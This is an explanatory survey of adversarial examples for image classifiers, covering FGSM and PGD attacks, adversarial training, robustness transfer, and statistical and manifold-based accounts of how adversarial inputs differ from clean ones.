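# The distribution gap between clean and adversarial inputs, and its effect on the transfer of robustness between neural networks

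## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the meanings of transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007, which on the network's numerical scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. The changes themselves were not gibbon-like, and GoogLeNet labelled the pattern of changes alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

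Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Proposed explanations include the near-linear behaviour of networks, patterns in the data, and features crowded into too few dimensions. The most widely studied remedy is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. This takes a lot of computation, so people would like to do it once and then reuse the robust network for other tasks, or copy its robustness into a smaller network. However, much of the robustness is often lost in the transfer. One common explanation is that adversarial inputs produce activations inside a network that are distributed differently from those of the clean (unmodified) inputs they came from, and a network adjusted to one kind of input may handle the other badly. The difference between the two distributions is the clean-adversarial gap.

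### Attacks and robust accuracy

A classifier with weights $\theta$ maps an image $x$, a list of pixel values, to a probability for each possible label and predicts the most probable label. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how far the output is from the correct label $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss on clean inputs. An attacker changes the image to raise the loss while $\theta$ stays fixed.

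The attacker must keep the change to the image, $\delta$, within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The most common rule is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, the standard budget is 8/255 of the brightness range. Other work limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$, written $\|\delta\|_2$, which allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay the same. Both rules are fairly crude approximations of whether a person would notice the change.

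Goodfellow and his co-authors made their gibbon in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, then moves each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the stronger, repeated version the standard attack. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

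$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than the budget. The attack starts from a random point within the budget around $x$. It then repeatedly moves each pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss and applies $\Pi$, which clips any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed perturbation, since the loss has many local maxima. But when Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

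Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy whose robust accuracy at 8/255 was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On the late-2020 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust networks, their model had 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standardised ensemble of attacks. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

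### Adversarial training

Early adversarial training mixed the two kinds of input. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions, and the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That success was partly an artefact of the weak attack. Mądry's group later found that, at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD at all. Their own objective puts the worst case inside the training problem:

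$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack: for each training image, drawn from the data distribution $D$, find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the results. In practice each training step runs PGD against the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images, and updates $\theta$. (Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies using that gradient when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum exact. Neither holds for real networks, though training works anyway.)

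This objective has no separate clean term. In principle it does not need one, because the zero perturbation is always within the budget, so a network with low worst-case loss on an image also has low loss on the clean image. In practice, networks do not reach low worst-case loss everywhere. Mądry and colleagues found that network size matters. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

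Adversarial training also lowers the clean accuracy of larger networks, though by less. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust networks with ordinary ones. For the 41 CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 budget with an ordinary counterpart of exactly the same architecture, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 7.9 points on average. The most robust network in that comparison reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Progress at this level takes a great deal of computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes a network with 74% robust accuracy that took 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. It also cites a scaling law under which reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take some $10^{30}$ operations.

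### The 2013 observations

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the attack the other way round from PGD. Where PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss, they fixed a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

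where $f$ is the classifier's predicted label and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values legal. They solved this approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method.

The changes were tiny. For AlexNet, the leading ImageNet classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the network classified all the published examples as "ostrich", whatever they showed. Random noise of similar size doesn't have this effect. On handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of images correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The method worked on every image the group tried, in every network they studied.

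Adversarial examples also carried over to other networks, which was more surprising, because one would expect a minimal perturbation to exploit accidents of a single training run. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images into two halves and trained networks of the same shape on each. Examples made for the first network barely carried over to the second, giving it an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the perturbations slightly, to a standard deviation of 0.1, raised the error rate to 43%, while noise of that size gave 2.7%.

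"Intriguing properties of neural networks" offers a tentative explanation for why a network can generalise well to new images and still fail on near-copies of them. It suggests that adversarial inputs have extremely low probability, so they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every test image. This explanation distinguishes the distribution of clean inputs from that of adversarial inputs, which ordinary training data hardly cover.

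### Three things called transfer

Szegedy's group observed attack transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network also makes another network err. This matters for security because an attacker can prepare the example on their own network. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that transferred attacks still succeed against commercial models that take both images and text. Robust networks resist transferred attacks better than direct ones, but their accuracy depends heavily on which network the attack was made for. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 64.2% accurate on seven-step PGD examples made for an independently trained robust copy. On examples made for an ordinarily trained copy, it was 86.0% accurate, barely below its accuracy on clean images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found the same pattern across a large collection of networks. Adversarially trained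 networks produce examples that transfer better, especially to other robust networks, so making a network more robust can also make it more useful for attacking others.

A separate line of research examines whether robust networks are better starting points for new tasks when nobody is attacking. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks to twelve other image datasets. They first froze each backbone, the pretrained part of a network that turns an image into features, and trained only a new final layer. The robust backbones had higher average accuracy on all twelve datasets, though on three of them by less than a quarter of a point. The largest gains were on CIFAR-10 (95.50% against 81.29%) and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes (81.16% against 60.08%). When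 they retrained all the weights, most of the advantage disappeared. The robust networks reached 98.70% against 97.72% on CIFAR-10, and they tied or did slightly worse on three other datasets.

Those CIFAR gains are probably due in part to image size. Small CIFAR images lack fine detail when enlarged to ImageNet dimensions, so a backbone that ignores fine detail loses little. Salman and colleagues found that backbones trained with large budgets worked best on CIFAR, while budgets roughly ten times smaller worked best on the other datasets. When they shrank every dataset to CIFAR's resolution and enlarged it again, the difference largely disappeared. They offered this as support for a hypothesis and left the underlying cause open. A concurrent study, *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), also found that robust starting points gave higher clean accuracy, with fewer training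 examples and fewer passes through the data.

In *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) disputed that robustness itself causes better transfer. Their counterexample supposes that natural images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Accuracy on a new task depends only on how the network behaves on that surface, but an attack can move an image off it, so a network can behave arbitrarily badly off the surface without affecting the new task. They credited regularisation instead, meaning any constraint on the functions a network can learn, and adversarial training sometimes acts as such a constraint. They also found datasets on which more robust networks transferred worse. Their theorem is limited because it bounds the loss on the new task minus the loss on the old one, and that difference can shrink simply because the network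 got worse at the old task.

These clean accuracies don't measure the adapted network's resistance to attack. Robustness transfer means passing such resistance from one network to another network or task. Its main appeal is saving money on adversarial training. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes the hope for "robust foundation models", which one party would train adversarially once, during pretraining, and everyone else could reuse cheaply.

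There are four main ways to transfer robustness. Linear probing needs the least computation. It keeps the robust backbone frozen and trains a new final layer on clean images from the new task, as *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) did with a robust ImageNet network. The hope is that an attack that can barely change the features will barely change predictions based on them. Fine-tuning on clean data also updates the backbone, which usually suits the new task better, but the training loss does not reward robustness.

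Robust fine-tuning continues adversarial training on the new task. According to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), it takes up to ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It also makes the meaning of "transfer" less clear, because the new training itself creates robustness. Robust fine-tuning can even start from an ordinary backbone, as in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), so the fair comparison is with adversarial training from scratch. Adversarial distillation can transfer robustness without copying weights. A student network, often a smaller one, learns to match a robust teacher's output probabilities on adversarial examples.

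### Batch normalization and the argument from the gap

Many of these networks contain a component that stores statistics of its inputs explicitly, and it is the natural place to look for a distribution gap. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that rescales each activation channel. For an activation $x$ in one channel with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the layer computes

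$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and an offset that the network learns. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current mini-batch, the small group of images that the network processes together. Afterwards the layer uses fixed estimates for the training data as a whole. Ioffe and Szegedy noted that the normalised values have mean 0 and variance 1 as long as everything in a mini-batch comes from the same distribution. If adversarial inputs shift a channel's mean, statistics estimated on clean images will leave them off-centre, and statistics estimated on a mixture will not quite fit either kind.

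With that in place, the argument that the clean-adversarial gap explains failed robustness transfer runs as follows.

1. A network receives clean and adversarial inputs as different distributions. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) proposed that they come from "two different domains". In its experiments, adversarial training followed by fine-tuning on clean images gave an ImageNet classifier 3.3 points more accuracy than adversarial training alone. That fits the proposal, although extra practice on clean images would help with clean images on almost any theory.
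2. Serving both distributions with the same parameters is hard. The collapse of small networks under PGD training and the clean accuracy that larger ones give up both point this way. They would also follow if classifying every point within the budget were simply a harder problem than classifying its centre.
3. Transfer fits the receiving network to only one of the distributions, or to adversarial inputs made for another network. Linear probing and clean fine-tuning use clean images only. Distillation can use examples made against the teacher, and the 86.0% figure above shows how little an attack built for one network may trouble another.
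4. Therefore the receiving network loses robustness.

Premise 3 cannot explain poor robustness after robust fine-tuning, because this method trains the receiving network on adversarial examples made against that same network on the new task. With any of the transfer routes, robust accuracy could also drop because the new task needs features that the robust backbone never learned, the student is too small, or the optimisation went badly. A drop is therefore weak evidence for the gap unless the experiment controls for these other causes.

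## In what sense adversarial inputs follow a different distribution

Clean inputs have a distribution in the ordinary sense. The data distribution $D$ describes how often each labelled image $(x, y)$ turns up when someone collects photographs by a given process. Adversarial inputs exist only once someone has chosen a network and attacked it, so their distribution needs a separate definition.

Let $A_{f,\varepsilon}(x, y)$ be the image that an attack $A$, run against a network $f$ with budget $\varepsilon$, makes from a clean image $x$ with label $y$. The adversarial distribution is then the distribution of

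$$\left(A_{f,\varepsilon}(x, y),\; y\right) \quad \text{with } (x, y) \sim D.$$

To sample from the adversarial distribution, one draws a clean example, attacks it, and keeps the original label. If the attack starts from a random point, as PGD does, the choice of that point is also part of the random draw. The distribution also includes attacked images that $f$ still classifies correctly, so for a robust network many samples are not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

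Since $f$ appears in the definition, every network has its own adversarial distribution. The distribution differs between a student and its teacher, and between two points in a single network's training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, found that attacked images carry recognisable traces of the network they were made to fool. They used seven methods to attack 135 image classifiers, covering every combination of five architectures, three filter sizes, three activation functions and three levels of weight sparsity. They then trained a separate network to identify the classifier's properties from the attacked images or the perturbations. It could do so on examples it had not seen, and when an attack made for one network was used on another, it could identify properties of the original target.

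The adversarial distribution also depends on the attack. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full budget, while PGD can change a pixel by any amount up to the budget, so the two produce different distributions from the same network, images and budget. The clean and adversarial distributions coincide when the budget $\varepsilon$ is 0 and can move apart as it grows. The term "the adversarial distribution" therefore means little unless the network, attack and budget are specified.

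It is easy to show that the clean and adversarial distributions differ in at least one sense. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that they must, because otherwise the network would classify adversarial inputs correctly. A more exact version uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. "The network classifies this input correctly" is an event, so

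$$\text{total variation distance} \;\ge\; \text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}.$$

The distance is at least 0.9478 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, and at least 0.415 for the robust network of Mądry and colleagues under twenty steps of PGD.

However, this bound applies to images together with their labels. If an attack exchanged every cat photograph for a dog photograph and vice versa, the collection of images would stay the same and only the labels would be wrong. A small pixel budget presumably rules that out, but accuracy still can't show whether the images alone follow a different distribution.

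### Covariate shift and natural corruptions

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because of covariate shift, and compared this to training a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

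The comparison with house numbers leaves out that the distribution of adversarial inputs depends on the network $f$. House numbers don't change when someone retrains the network on them, so the new network can learn their distribution. An attacker, however, responds to the retrained network with a new attack, which changes the distribution again. Adversarial training therefore has to regenerate its examples at every step, and a fixed set of adversarial images is a poor substitute.

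A perturbation within the attack budget can also change the correct label, although attackers assume it does not. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that benchmark attacks make about 10% of CIFAR-10 adversarial test images invalid for human viewers. Some perturbations added attributes of birds, deer or dogs, and others made the image look warped. Even a ten-step PGD attack of the kind used in training produced an image that people could take for either a dog or a horse. For such images the relation between input and label has changed, and a network that is marked wrong on them may be agreeing with people.

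Natural corruptions such as blur are closer to ordinary covariate shift. A blurring filter does not depend on the network's weights, so the blurred distribution is the same for every classifier. Depending on the measure, a corruption can be a larger statistical change than an attack, even though no adversary designed it.

### Close in distance, with almost no overlap

One natural measure of the gap between clean and adversarial inputs is the transport distance, which is the average distance images must move to turn one distribution into the other under the best possible plan. One possible plan is to move every clean image to its own adversarial version, which changes no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. If distance is measured by the largest pixel change, the transport distance is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ for any network and any attack that respects the $\varepsilon$ budget, so the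 gap is always tiny by this measure.

Two distributions this close can still barely overlap. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose these are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.25$ on a brightness scale of length 1. Real images are nothing like this, but the assumption makes the arithmetic easy. An attacker picks one fixed pattern $s$ of +1s and −1s and adds $\frac{8}{255}s$ to every image.

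Each value moves by $0.0314 / 0.25$, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Someone who saw a single value and had to guess whether the image was clean would be right about 52.5% of the time. But someone who knows $s$ can add up all 3,072 values with the matching signs, which amounts to measuring the image along the direction $s/\sqrt{3072}$. The random variation along that direction still has standard deviation 0.25, while the small shifts all add up:

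$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sigma} = \frac{0.0314 \times 55.4}{0.25} \approx 7.$$

The two distributions are about 7 standard deviations apart along the pattern. A threshold halfway between them misclassifies about one image in 4,000, and the total variation distance is about 0.9995. The transport distance is still exactly 8/255, because it measures how far images must move to turn one distribution into the other, not how easily the two can be told apart.

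This separation depends heavily on the images sharing a pattern. Suppose instead that the attacker draws a fresh random pattern for each image. No direction now has a shifted mean, because the plus and minus signs cancel over many images. What remains is a slight increase in spread, since each value's variance rises from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2$, which is about 1.6%. The best evidence left in a single image is roughly the sum of its squared values, and for this sum the separation is

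$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}} \approx 0.6$$

standard deviations. A detector would be right about 62% of the time, down from more than 99.9%, although every pixel has moved exactly as far as before.

Actual attacks presumably fall between these cases. The gradient differs from image to image, but it always passes through the same weights, and the traces that Yao and colleagues recovered would be hard to explain if the patterns had nothing in common. How much the patterns share has to be measured, and it affects how many images a statistical test needs.

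### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test takes two collections of images and asks whether they could have come from the same distribution. The one that researchers have mostly applied to adversarial inputs uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The idea is to look for a function whose average differs as much as possible between the two distributions, choosing from a restricted class of smooth functions. For a suitable class this has a closed form in terms of a kernel $k(a, b)$, which scores how similar two inputs are:

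$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, z)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent clean inputs, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent adversarial ones. The value is positive if inputs resemble others from their own group more than they resemble inputs from the other group. The kernel is usually Gaussian, $k(a,b) = \exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2h^2)$, where the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

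Any two finite samples differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the tester pools them, splits the pool at random many times, and recomputes the statistic for each split. If the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, the tester concludes that the distributions differ, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The power of a test is how often it detects a difference that exists.

Grosse and colleagues first measured distances between MNIST training images and altered images, averaging over sets of 1,000. They used MMD and the related energy distance, which uses plain distances instead of a kernel. Their attacks included FGSM, a saliency map attack that changes a few influential pixels, and an attack on decision trees.

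| Change to the digits | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified images) | 0.105 | 130.85 |
| FGSM, budget 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.90 |
| FGSM, budget 0.275 | 0.603 | 213.97 |
| Saliency map attack, about 20 pixels | 0.140 | 137.63 |
| Decision tree attack, about 1 pixel | 0.100 | 130.71 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | 135.00 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 | 128.52 |

Even the ranking of the changes by size depends on the distance measure. Blur moves the digits further than the stronger FGSM attack does when measured by MMD. But blurred digits are slightly closer to the training images than unmodified digits are when measured by energy distance. Grosse and colleagues write that blur raises only the energy distance, but their figures show the opposite.

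They then ran the MMD test with a Gaussian kernel on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given sample size if the test found a difference in all 200 repetitions. With clean samples, the test found no difference about 95% of the time, as it should. On the digits, confident detection took 50 images for FGSM and 100 for the saliency map attack. The test never confidently detected the decision tree attack on digits, even with 500 images, which is not surprising since that attack changes one pixel on average.

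The FGSM perturbation of 0.275 in these results is almost nine times the standard CIFAR-10 budget, and handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs. The test needed only ten images to detect an attack on a linear classifier, which had a slightly smaller budget of 0.25. That would fit the Gaussian example, since a linear classifier's weights give the same attack direction for every image pushed towards a given class. But the MMD for this attack was 0.524, a little below FGSM's, so shared patterns may not fully explain why so few images were enough.

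Later tests did not detect the difference. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced this failure on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to the design of the test, mainly its Gaussian kernel. This kernel treats all directions in pixel space alike, so the test needs many observations to find a difference confined to a few of them. In the fixed-pattern example, the average squared distance is 384 between two clean images and 387 between a clean image and a shifted one, while the distance for individual pairs varies by about 10 either way. A test whose kernel depends only on these distances has to average over many pairs to detect a shift that the right projection reveals in one image.

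Gao and colleagues therefore compared images by their activations in the second-to-last layer of a trained classifier. They combined this similarity with an ordinary Gaussian kernel on the images so that the test could still, in principle, detect any difference between the distributions. Earlier tests had not optimised the kernel's bandwidth. Gao and colleagues chose the kernel settings that maximised the test's estimated power on part of the data, then ran the test on the rest.

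Gao and colleagues' last objection was that the reshuffling procedure assumes independent draws, which adversarial inputs may not be. An attacker might make four versions of the same photograph, or attack the images the network was trained on. In both cases they measured more dependence among the attacked images than among clean ones, and found that ordinary tests could produce false alarms more often than the nominal 5%. They replaced the reshuffling with a "wild bootstrap", a resampling method designed for dependent data.

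With these changes, the test detected all six attacks they tried at a budget of 8/255, using sets of 500 images, and had higher power than the existing tests they compared it with. It also worked when the activations came from one network and the attack had targeted another. When the attack had to keep the test statistic low as well as raise the classification loss, the share of images that fooled the classifier fell from 100% to 61.34%, and the test still detected the adversarial images.

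This is good evidence that the distributions differ, but it most clearly shows a difference in activations. An attack succeeds by changing what the last layers compute, so one would expect the difference to appear there. Gao and colleagues compared the layers of one network and found a larger discrepancy in the late layers than in the early ones. A gap that is hard to find in pixels can therefore be large at the classifier's final layer. This activation gap matters more for robustness transfer than the pixel gap does, because a transferred backbone passes its activations to the new classifier.

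Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argued that even a good kernel leaves MMD looking for the wrong thing. MMD compares averages in the kernel's feature space, whereas adversarial inputs often differ from clean ones in how widely their activations spread. Their simplest alternative measures the spread of each group,

$$V = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u)] - \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')],$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the activations of two independent inputs from the same group, and takes the squared difference between the clean and the suspect value. A second statistic adds random noise to each image several times and records how the activations vary in response. The full method, USAD, combines the two.

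The spread statistic was much better than the test of Gao and colleagues at detecting attacks from small samples. Zhou and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at 4/255, half the standard budget. Given ten images, the earlier test detected the attack 29.2% of the time, while the spread statistic detected it every time. With fifty images, the earlier test reached 83.2%. The spread statistic also did better when most of the images were clean. When 80% of a batch of fifty were clean, it detected the attack 77.8% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the earlier test, which is about that test's false-alarm rate.

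With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so given enough images it would detect this difference in spread too. The result concerns how many images the test needs, and it depends on the attacker not knowing about the test. When Zhou and colleagues designed an attack to evade the spread statistic, the statistic's detection rate on ten images fell from 100% to 18.6%. USAD still detected the attacks designed against it 81.8% of the time, and 100% of the time with thirty images. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a harmless change in the data can trigger such a test, since it responds to any difference in distribution, whether or not an adversary caused it.

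The spread result bears on batch normalization, because an adversarial distribution could disturb a channel's variance while leaving its mean roughly where it was.

### Low-density regions and the data manifold

Two-sample tests show that the distributions differ without showing where adversarial inputs lie. A popular answer is that they lie where clean inputs almost never do. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested something like this in 2013, and Song and colleagues tested it with PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to an entire image by predicting each value from the ones before it:

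$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

PixelCNN was trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, so it had no information about any attack or classifier. It assigned each new image a probability, which was then ranked among those of the training images. If a new image came from the same distribution as the training images, its rank should be equally likely to fall anywhere. The ranks of clean test images were spread almost exactly this evenly, while those of adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 8/255 were concentrated at the low-probability end. The adversarial images' probabilities were typically several orders of magnitude lower.

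Random noise also makes images improbable. Song and colleagues measured improbability in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each value of the image. Of 10,000 clean test images, 175 needed more than 4.5 bits per dimension. After the researchers added random noise of up to 8/255, 9,874 did. The noise reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 92.0% to 87.3%, whereas the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, reduced it to 0% at the same budget. Low density alone therefore cannot explain why a network fails.

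Song and colleagues answered with a hypothetical version of the same classifier that outputs a random label whenever an image needs 4.5 bits or more. Its clean accuracy would still be about 90.6%, but its accuracy on noisy images would drop to about 11.0%. Clean data hardly distinguish this classifier from the original, so the original's resistance to noise must come from the way such networks generalise and not from the data. The point is fair, but it limits the low-density account as much as it defends it. If clean data leave a network's behaviour in sparse regions open, the account needs a further explanation of why networks tolerate one improbable direction and fail completely in another.

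Song and colleagues also tested this explanation by trying to undo the shift. Their defence, PixelDefend, replaces each value in an image, one at a time, with the value within 16/255 that PixelCNN considers most probable. This raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy under the basic iterative method from 0% to 46%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. The improvement is consistent with a distribution shift, but rewriting every pixel would also break up a delicate perturbation whatever its probability. Most of the attacks were also not designed to counter the defence. Song and colleagues tried attacking the classifier and PixelDefend together, but the gradients vanished and the attack left the images unchanged, so its failure is weak evidence that no better attack exists.

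A stronger claim is that adversarial examples leave the data manifold, the thin surface of natural images that Xu and colleagues assumed in their counterexample. Nobody knows where this surface is for photographs, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known manifold. They randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, so that every valid image corresponded to a known setting of these transformations.

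They attacked classifiers of these letters with a form of PGD, with a budget of 0.3, and then searched for the valid image closest to each adversarial example. This was almost always the original image, at a distance almost exactly equal to the size of the perturbation, so the attack had moved the images off the surface at nearly a right angle. The same held for EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the surface from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

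This confirms that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but a completely random perturbation would also leave it at nearly a right angle. With the letter and font fixed, the manifold has only six dimensions in a space of 784 pixel values, so a random perturbation would on average have under 1% of its squared length along the manifold. Like low density, this property is common to the perturbations that fool a network and many that don't.

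Nor do adversarial examples have to leave the manifold. Stutz and colleagues defined an on-manifold adversarial example as an image $\tilde{x}$ that the network misclassifies although, under the true data distribution, the original label $y$ is still the most probable one:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \ne y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other label } y'.$$

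To find such images, they left the pixels alone and attacked the settings from which the image is generated. If a decoder turns settings $z$ into an image, the attack looks for the small change $\zeta$ in

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\left(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\right)$$

that most raises the loss. For the artificial letters they had an exact decoder. For EMNIST, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, they trained a separate generative model for each class, so that changing the settings would not change the class. The attack succeeded on all of them. It removed the tail of a handwritten 8, for example, or the collar of a pullover, where ordinary attacks add what looks like noise.

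So it is false that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but the narrower claim that standard pixel attacks produce off-manifold examples still holds. On-manifold examples were significantly harder to find and usually changed the image more, so an attack limited to small pixel changes is unlikely to produce them. The evidence is weaker outside the artificial letters, because the generative models only approximate the manifold and some of their images lie slightly off it. Most of the face images were also not very realistic.

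More training data also affects the two kinds of example differently. Stutz and colleagues varied the number of clean training images from 250 to 40,000. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks on normally trained networks barely changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, like those a network makes on a test set, but found by deliberate search. On-manifold attacks still produce a different distribution from the clean one because they concentrate on images that the network gets wrong, though the clean data could have contained any of those images.

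## Explanations from linearity and from features in the data

Random noise also makes images improbable but rarely fools a network, so the direction of the change must explain adversarial examples. In one influential account, that direction follows from the arithmetic of linear functions. In another, it comes from patterns in the training data that predict the label but that people cannot see. The two accounts lead to different views of what the clean-adversarial gap is.

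### The linear account

Early speculation blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed the opposite, that networks are too linear. Consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one of two classes depending on whether this score, $w^\top x$, is positive or negative. Suppose the correct class is the positive one. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight:

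$$w^\top(x+\delta) = w^\top x - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a linear model's weights average 0.01 in size and an attack can change each value by up to 8/255, it can lower the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. In logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, a drop of that size would lower a 62% confidence in the correct class to 38%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically changes by only about 0.017.

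The effect grows with the number of pixels. A 224-by-224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so with weights of the same size the score would move by about 47. Trained weights are probably smaller for larger images. But even if they shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of values, the change would still be seven times as large as on CIFAR-10.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 0.25. FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier like this one. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. A fast attack designed for linear functions should then work on deep networks too, and FGSM does. As the researchers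 increased the size of an FGSM perturbation, a deep network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of sizes. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, which helps explain why an example made for one network so often fools another.

For comparison, they attacked a network built from radial basis functions, which, unlike linear units, respond only near a stored point. The network still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. This suggests that linear responses explain the high confidence of adversarial errors, though they may not explain all of the errors.

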